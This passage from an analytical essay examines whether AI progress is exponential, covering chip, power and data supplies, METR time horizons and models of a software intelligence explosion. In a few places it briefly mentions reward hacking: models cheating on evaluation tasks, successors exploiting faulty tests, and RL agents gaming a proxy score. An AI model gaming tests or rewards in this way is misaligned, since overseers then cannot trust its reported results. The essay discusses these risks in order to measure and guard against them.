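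Broader measurements also show computing power growing exponentially while performance rises linearly. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over roughly the same period, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Epoch AI reports a rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, so the kind of model seems to matter as well as the amount of computing power.

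### What fifteen points are worth

The same results look quite different when expressed as odds. A score of 20% means one success for every four failures, and 80% means four successes for every failure, so the odds have risen 16-fold. If that rise is spread evenly over four tenfold increases in computing power, the odds double each time, which gives scores of 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. The straight line gave 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. No real benchmark is precise enough to reliably tell the two sequences apart.

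If compute grew tenfold every year, the score would rise linearly over this range, while the odds of success would grow exponentially. The model's purpose determines which measure matters more.

For a student who wants help with single exam questions, the score itself is a reasonable measure. Long jobs are different, because one mistake can ruin all the work. Suppose a job has ten steps, a mistake in any of them is fatal, and mistakes happen independently. A model that gets each step right 65% of the time finishes the job 1.3% of the time. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60% of the time. Each increase is 15 points, but the first leaves the model nearly useless for the job and the second makes it fairly useful. (Real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so they may do better than this. They also tend to repeat some mistakes, which can make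 them worse.)

When a computer can check the answers, even a tiny change in a score can matter. Success rates of one in a million and one in a thousand both round to zero on most charts. But if each attempt at a proof costs $1, raising the rate from the first to the second cuts the expected cost of a proof from $1 million to $1,000.

Usefulness can also jump when a score passes a threshold. If an employee has to check all of a model's work, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% may save little time, because checking takes just as long. A further rise to 99.9% might let the employer stop the checks, which would save far more. Once a model is reliable enough for a job, however, higher scores on a test of that job add almost no usefulness.

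## Supplies of chips, data and electricity

A test score can rise steadily while compute grows exponentially, but only as long as there are enough chips, electricity to run them and training data. Several organisations now track these supplies, so there are figures for this part of the growth claim.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). More compute can come from more chips, faster chips or longer training runs.

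| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| More chips in the leading AI supercomputers | 1.6-fold |
| Faster chips | 1.6-fold |
| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold |
| Combined | 3.6-fold |

The estimates for chips come from an Epoch AI study of supercomputers, summarised in the Superintelligence newsletter article *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Epoch AI estimated the growth in training time from 38 language models. Multiplied together, the estimates give less than fivefold growth, probably in part because they cover different years and different machines. Companies may also have given a larger share of each supercomputer to a single run, or switched to less precise numbers, which let the same chip do more calculations a second.

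Longer runs will probably stop helping first. A company that wants a model ready by a certain date can start training early and get more calculating time, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate $g$, a run that starts at time $s$ and ends at time $T$ is worth

$$e^{gs}\,(T-s)$$

This is largest when the run lasts $1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Compared with an 18-month run, a run that started 9.4 months later and finished at the same time would be three times as efficient, so in 8.6 months it would do what the earlier run would need about 26 months to do.

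Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips, if they could get them.

Epoch AI measures the world's supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is close to the path in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, 1.65-fold from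 production and 1.35-fold from better chips.

Growth in chip sales has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But the computing power of the Google chips shipped by their supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

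Higher spending accounts for 57% of this growth on a logarithmic scale, and better performance per dollar accounts for the other 43%. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the annual growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so spending must have grown by nearly 70% a year, which matches the growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies.

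### Packaging, memory and communication

Nvidia's AI chips combine parts from different factories. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory hold the data for those calculations. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them.

Some of these parts are scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of this kind of packaging, but only about 12% of the supply of the most advanced logic dies. A shortage of memory or packaging could therefore hold up production even when logic dies were plentiful.

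Factories respond to shortages by adding capacity. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI found that this expansion eased the packaging shortage during 2025, and that memory then became the bottleneck. The memory shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

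Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that AI grew so fast partly because it could take over existing capacity. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Memory makers can convert production in a similar way, but the essay cites an analyst's forecast that AI would take more than half of all computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The resulting shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones. Once AI uses all of the existing capacity, it can no longer grow by taking over more of it.

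AI has more room to grow in its use of logic dies. It used 12% of the advanced logic dies made in 2025, so its use could grow about eightfold before it equaled that year's total output. At 1.65-fold growth a year, the rate of production growth in the AI 2027 forecast, that would take a little over four years. After that, AI companies would have to rely on better chips and new factories.

A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory speed, which often limits how fast a model runs. Epoch AI found that the total memory speed of AI chips had grown 4.1-fold a year. It also combined calculation, memory and communication between chips into one index of the world's capacity to run AI agents. That index had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, as counted in H100-equivalents.

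Communication matters more in training, because a large model is spread over thousands of chips that have to combine their results after every step. Adding chips shortens the calculations in each step, but signals still take time to travel. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated for Epoch AI in 2024 that three-month runs would start to waste much of their computing power above about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations, and that delays would make runs above about $2 \times 10^{31}$ infeasible.

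Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach the lower of those two limits in late 2027 and the upper one in early 2032. Engineers could raise both limits with faster links, or with training methods that let chips exchange results less often.

### Who pays for the chips

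Five technology companies made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the IEA expected a further rise of 75% in 2026. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Epoch AI estimated total spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

Companies can't pay for this construction out of income for much longer. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. The IEA concluded that the pace of construction would therefore depend on investors' mood.

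That mood worsened in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Lower share prices don't affect chips already in use, but they make it more expensive to raise money for new ones.

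The stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. It tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the chips were new by the end of that year. If companies kept spending the same amount and got 49% more for their money each year, the stock would double in the first year, grow 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and eventually grow about 1.5-fold a year. Even if spending halved, the stock would grow by half in the first year.

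The leading AI companies have some room to grow faster than the world's supply of chips because they don't yet use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational computing power at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share would reach 80% in just under five years. They could then keep up that pace only if the world's computing power also grew fourfold a year.

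That would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold every year ($4/1.49$). From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $52 trillion in 2031, approaching half of today's gross world product. Epoch AI concluded that such growth would be possible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### Electricity grows much more slowly

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. In 2025 they used 485 terawatt-hours, a rise of 17%, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in all electricity demand at 3%.

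In its spring 2026 analysis, the agency projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* that November raised this to 1,000 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The higher figure implies annual growth of

$$\left(\frac{1{,}000}{485}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 16\%$$

The computing power of new AI chips, by contrast, has been growing by 150% a year. Part of the difference is that data centres also do other work, such as hosting websites and storing files. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030, growing by about 25% a year. If they used a third of all data-centre electricity in 2025 (an illustrative figure), other data centres' use would need to grow by only 8% a year for the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours.

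More efficient chips fill some of the remaining gap. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9, while its computing power grew about fourfold. Each watt therefore provided about a third more computing power than the year before.

But these gains are too small to reconcile the two trends. If electricity for AI grows by 25% a year and each watt does a third more computing each year, computing power grows about 1.7-fold a year, or 13-fold by 2030. At 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost 100-fold by then. Either efficiency has to improve much faster than it did at OpenAI, or the IEA's projection is too low, or growth in AI computing power will slow sharply.

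The IEA's projection may be low. OpenAI has forecast a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the additional capacity would use nearly 90 terawatt-hours a year at full load, about a sixth of the increase the agency expects by 2030. But planned data centres often open late or not at all, and the agency considers faster growth less likely before 2030 than afterwards because of shortages along the supply chain.

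The world could easily produce the extra electricity, since data centres would still use only around 3% of the total in 2030. Getting a lot of it to one place quickly is harder. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and connecting it to the grid can be slow, so some American developers are building their own gas-fired power stations. According to the IEA, supplying a data centre reliably this way takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. Gas turbines are also in short supply.

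The energy AI needs for a given task is falling much faster than chips' performance per watt is improving. The IEA reports that it has fallen at least tenfold a year, because better software and smaller models add to the gains from chips. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But an agent's task or a generated video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, so a user who switches from queries to agents can cancel two or three years of savings.

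### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Running one H100 in a data centre therefore takes about as much power as 70 brains.

The comparison looks far worse for training. If the 200,000 GPUs that xAI used for Grok 4 were all H100s, their rated power was 140 megawatts, or about 280 with the rest of the data centre. About 14 million brains use that much power. In one month at that power, the site would use about 204 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the site's monthly use would equal that of about 58,000 brains from birth to age 20.

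Hinton weighed this energy use against the benefits of digital copies. But a company trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people. If one H100 handles 100 conversations at a time, each uses 14 watts, which is less than a brain uses. On energy alone, the brain is still a very good computer, and it doesn't need a grid connection, although biology is the limitation in the growth claim.

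### How long the text will last

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2024 they put the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for its quality and for the benefit of training on it more than once. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

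The date can be roughly calculated from the trend in compute. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that the most efficient way to use more compute is to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a fivefold increase in compute requires $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as much text. The Chinese model Qwen3 had about 36 trillion tokens of training data in April 2025, some of it synthetic. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a similar model would need 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2027. If the stock of text were 100 trillion tokens, the date would be mid-2026, and if it were 1,000 trillion, mid-2029.

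In 2022 the same group expected good text to run out before 2026. It later revised its estimate because carefully filtered web pages worked well and because training models on the same text a few times is useful. Developers can also use video, private documents and text generated by other models. These sources will help less than the same amount of good new writing, so running out of good text is likely to make progress gradually more expensive.

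*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more data of other kinds wouldn't help much. Even if everyone wore a camera and a microphone, the recordings would add little, because books already contain the most important things people have learned, in condensed form. That may be true of facts, but it seems less true of physical skills, which people seldom write down in enough detail for a robot to use.

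### Can RL make its own data?

Silver's answer to the data shortage is for agents to generate their own experience. This works very well where there is a simulator or a checker. AlphaZero could generate as many Go games as it needed by playing itself, and Lean can check any number of attempted proofs. In these areas, the supply of data depends only on compute.

Even there, somebody has to provide the problems. AlphaProof's 80 million practice statements, for example, came from about a million problems that people had written.

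For work such as programming or bookkeeping, companies have to build training environments. An environment for a programming task might contain a copy of a company's code, the tools an engineer would use, a description of a bug and hidden tests that determine the reward. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

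If a specialist costs $100 an hour and needs ten hours to write a task and make sure a model can't cheat on it, each task costs $1,000, and $1 billion buys a million of them. Commissioning 48,000 tasks, the number of mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues used, would cost $48 million. Training on those problems took only 200 steps.

A model also stops learning from a task once it always solves it. The developer then needs harder tasks, which take specialists longer to write and check. AI models can do a growing part of this work, which will probably lower prices. However, if a model writes faulty tests, its successor will learn to exploit them, so somebody has to find the faults.

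An agent has to learn from the real world when neither a simulator nor a checker is good enough. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that a simulation is only as good as the assumptions people put into it. Sony AI's engineers could correct their simulator's error about fast smashes because measuring a ball's flight takes less than a second.

### Waiting for results

Many other results take much longer. The figures in the table are round numbers for illustration.

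| Source of feedback | Time for one result | Results in a row in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 1 second | About 32 million |
| Tests of a large program | 10 minutes | About 53,000 |
| Overnight bacterial culture | 1 day | 365 |
| Company's quarterly accounts | 3 months | 4 |
| Five-year survival of patients | 5 years | 0.2 |

Copies of an AI can run many experiments side by side and pool the results. A laboratory with a thousand robots could test a thousand compounds overnight. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, more robots won't shorten the wait. Ten successive trials that each follow patients for five years take 50 years, no matter how clever the designer is.

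Researchers can sometimes measure a fast result in place of a slow one, such as tumour size after three months instead of survival after five years. This works only if the fast result predicts the slow one, and checking this takes at least one slow trial. An RL agent would make a bad substitute more dangerous, because it would search for whatever raised the substitute score.

Markets are noisy as well as slow. Suppose a trading strategy beats the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. After $n$ years the standard error of the average is $15/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 100 years for the average advantage to reach two standard errors. An agent could test the strategy in many markets at once, but markets tend to move together, and they change when other traders copy what works. Old price records are of limited help because they don't show how the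 market would have responded to the agent's trades.

One commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argued that, for growth to be exponential, AI that had already learned what people know would have to collect and test new information at an exponentially rising speed. Neither the commenter nor the essay's writer could think of a way to do that. Better experiments and simulators can raise the speed a good deal, but an exponential trend in chips doesn't speed up physical processes such as cell division.

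### How far away physics is

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how much effective compute could grow if physics were the only limit. They called the paper a rough note in which they had limited confidence.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
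| Better software | About 13 |
| Better chip technology | About 6 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, powered from space | About 9 more |

The software estimate puts a person's learning up to adulthood at about $10^{24}$ operations and assumes that GPT-6 would need $10^{29}$. If each GPT-6 operation were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by five orders of magnitude just by matching the efficiency of human learning. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 because people spend little of their lives studying, much of what they learn from is poor, and evolution had to fit the brain to biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

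Davidson and colleagues' starting point for training compute already looks too high. OpenAI has released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they reached about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations by September 2026, a thirtieth of that starting point. That would take 1.5 orders of magnitude off the estimate. The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain are much less certain, since nobody has built a learner that efficient.

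The chip estimate is better supported. At room temperature, a joule of energy can erase at most about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits, a bound known as Landauer's limit. If one operation erases ten bits, a chip could do at most $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule, though computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do more. Current chips do about $10^{13}$, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. The present kind of chip could achieve only about two of those orders, or a 200-fold gain. If efficiency keeps improving by a third a year, that gain will take 19 years and the whole 6.5 orders will take 52.

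Davidson and colleagues treated energy as the limit on the number of chips. AI chips consumed 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

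Software, chip technology and production on Earth together leave room for effective compute to grow by 24 orders of magnitude. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimated, this would take 24 years. But that rate depends on growth in spending that no economy could sustain for so long. Davidson and colleagues deliberately left out economics, regulation and diminishing returns, and said any of these could slow progress much earlier.

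*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that those earlier limits will flatten growth once AI reaches roughly the level of human knowledge. It lists compute, algorithms, data, experiments and the unpredictability of the world, and argues that any one of them is enough to do so. Part of this argument has not held up. The essay predicted that the slowing of Moore's law, the trend of fitting ever more transistors on a chip, would hold back computing power, but companies bought far more chips. And a system limited to human knowledge could not have produced the proofs of 2026.

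The writer conceded in the comments that the argument about algorithms was the weakest. People learn from far less text than language models do, so better learning methods must exist, unless evolution did most of the learning in advance. Another commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level.

The point about unpredictability is stronger. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. In problems like this, exponential growth in resources extends forecasts only linearly, and greater intelligence doesn't change how fast small errors grow.

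A single limit would not necessarily end the growth. When packaging ran short, TSMC built more capacity, and the shortage moved to memory. Each shortage takes time and money to fix, so a series of them would be more likely to slow growth than to stop it. If AI computing power grew 1.7-fold a year, as the IEA's projection and OpenAI's efficiency gains would together imply, its growth would still be exponential. A tenfold increase would take about four and a half years, compared with two and a half at the current growth rate of chip sales.

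## Measured progress and models of AI that speeds up its own research

Computing power is an input to AI progress, but the claim of exponential growth is about capability. Most tests of capability have a maximum score, so scores can't grow exponentially for long. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, avoids this limit by measuring capability in hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

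METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.
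2. Specialists attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long.
3. The model attempts each task six times, using software tools, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

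where $t$ is the task's length, $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls, and $h$ is the time horizon. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

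METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes that November, the figure AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

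METR (2026) estimated that the horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about seven each year. An earlier, smaller set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, or 4.6-fold growth a year. The estimated rate therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose title also describes AI capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

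### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are unusually tidy because a program can score them and they require no knowledge of a particular employer's code or customers. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. In one experiment listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

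The November update also tested judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results matter for AI research because much of that work is deciding what to try.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the METR trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted scores on a broader index into time horizons and estimated that in September 2026 the best models would complete 80% of METR-style tasks that are 26.7 hours long. The corresponding horizons for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are shorter by factors of 133 and 177. Some of the difference comes from comparing different models, and for the same models the factors were 33 and 41.

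The 80% threshold probably explains much of this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. The company's 50% horizon is therefore probably measured in hours, although its 80% horizon is only minutes. If one delegated task in six were impossible or too badly described for anyone to complete, success could never exceed 83%, even on the shortest tasks, and the 80% horizon would be tiny. Naam discusses this objection too. The company data is good evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but it is weaker evidence about the rate of growth, because employees may delegate harder tasks as the models improve.

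A success rate of 50% is too low for many jobs. In the example with a four-hour horizon, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes. However, if $\beta$ stays the same, the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor. METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. It has not measured the 99% horizon, and doing so would require many more very short tasks.

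A 50% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

Time horizons also leave out cost. If one model spends $50 on a four-hour task and its successor spends $1,000 on an eight-hour task, the horizon has doubled, but the cost per hour of human work has risen tenfold. An employer would care about both. The higher cost may not last, because the price of a given capability falls quickly after a model first reaches it, but a chart of horizons alone can hide how expensive the progress was.

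### Does an exponential fit best?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$, and finds the values that best explain all the scores together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

METR's curve has the same form if $C$ is the logarithm of the time horizon and $D$ is the logarithm of the task's length. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's index and as exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Neither chart shows that a model with twice the horizon is "twice as capable" in any broader sense.

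METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not adopt an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, so the position of any ceiling is unknown.

Epoch AI later tested four measures of progress since 2023. Progress had sped up on three: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a collection of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

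The data strongly favours exponential over linear growth in time horizons, and growth since 2023 seems faster than a single constant exponential rate would predict. The data doesn't show whether the growth rate rose once, when developers learned to train reasoning models, or is still rising. Continued acceleration would need a cause, and the most popular candidate is AI that does AI research.

### Good's argument and its missing number

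In 1965 I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people could. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

The argument is a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. If every improvement were half as large as the one before, the machines could improve forever and the total improvement would never reach twice the first one.

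Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a more exact version. It assumes that AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which then find further improvements. But these improvements also tend to get harder to find, because researchers usually find the easiest ones first.

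The result depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. In the table, each round lasts until total research has doubled, and the first round takes a year. Every round requires twice as much research as the one before, but software is $2^r$ times as efficient, so there are $2^r$ times as many AI researchers to do it. Each round therefore takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the previous one.

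| Round | Length if $r = 1.5$ | Efficiency at the end | Length if $r = 0.5$ | Efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2.8 times | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 8 times | 17 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 23 times | 24 months | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 4.2 months | 64 times | 34 months | 4 times |

With $r = 1.5$, the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. With $r = 0.5$, AI keeps improving its own software, but efficiency rises by the same amount each year, which is linear growth. Efficiency doubles every year only if $r$ is exactly 1. In this model, then, exponential growth is the borderline case between acceleration and slowdown, and self-improvement doesn't naturally lead to it.

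Historical data gives a rough idea of $r$. Forethought estimates that the software efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months. If the total amount of research doubled every nine months over the same period (a hypothetical figure), $r$ would be 1.5. Forethought concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so $r$ was probably above 1.

However, the computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so crediting the researchers with all of the progress overstates $r$ for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Estimates also differ widely between fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI put $r$ at about 1.4 for computer vision but only 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Forethought also cites a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved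 over several decades.

Training also takes time. If a new model needs three months of training, any round that depends on it must last at least three months. Forethought replies that AI researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, though that would leave less of the gains for making models more capable.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion is much too weak for such a strong claim. Accelerating growth rarely lasts long, and Good's scenario requires it to last until machines are far more intelligent than people.

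One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as in the early 1970s. This is a striking example of diminishing returns, but it doesn't imply a low $r$. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so $r$ was around 5. Ideas can become much harder to find and still pay for themselves several times over. (Chip companies also spent enormous sums on factories and equipment, so researchers don't deserve all the credit.)

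Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, exponentially more computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The argument is weaker for chess and Go than for weather forecasting, because the gains in those games are measured in Elo, and each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

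Thorstad's appeal to physical limits is less of a problem for a software intelligence explosion, which could be enormous and still end far short of those limits. He was right about the burden of proof at the time he wrote, because nobody had yet measured AI speeding up AI research, and supporters of the hypothesis had to argue mostly from analogy and from the possibility of a feedback loop. There is now some direct evidence, though it covers little more than a year.

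His remaining objection is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and for AI research that part may be computing power.

### When research needs chips as well as researchers

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of computing power. Economists describe production that needs two inputs with a formula called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With equal weight on both inputs, it is

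$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $K$ is computing power, $L$ is research labour by people or AI, and $Y$ is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The number $\rho$ describes how well $K$ and $L$ can replace each other. If $\rho$ is negative, progress requires both, and unlimited labour can't make up for a fixed number of chips.

Suppose $\rho = -0.2$ and computing power stays at 1. As labour grows without limit, $L^{-0.2}$ shrinks to zero, so the pace approaches

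$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-5} = 2^5 = 32$$

Even an infinite number of AI researchers would make software progress only 32 times as fast as today.

| Research labour | Pace if $\rho = -0.4$ | Pace if $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace if $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
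| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used $\rho = -0.4$, an estimate from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out early. In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research.

In the manufacturing data, the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Estimates of $\rho$ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, probably because companies find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful. AIs that did research and thought very fast might reorganise their work this way in days.

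Economic data also covers the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times.

Davidson also objects that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs would then grow during a software explosion, and the ceiling would rise.

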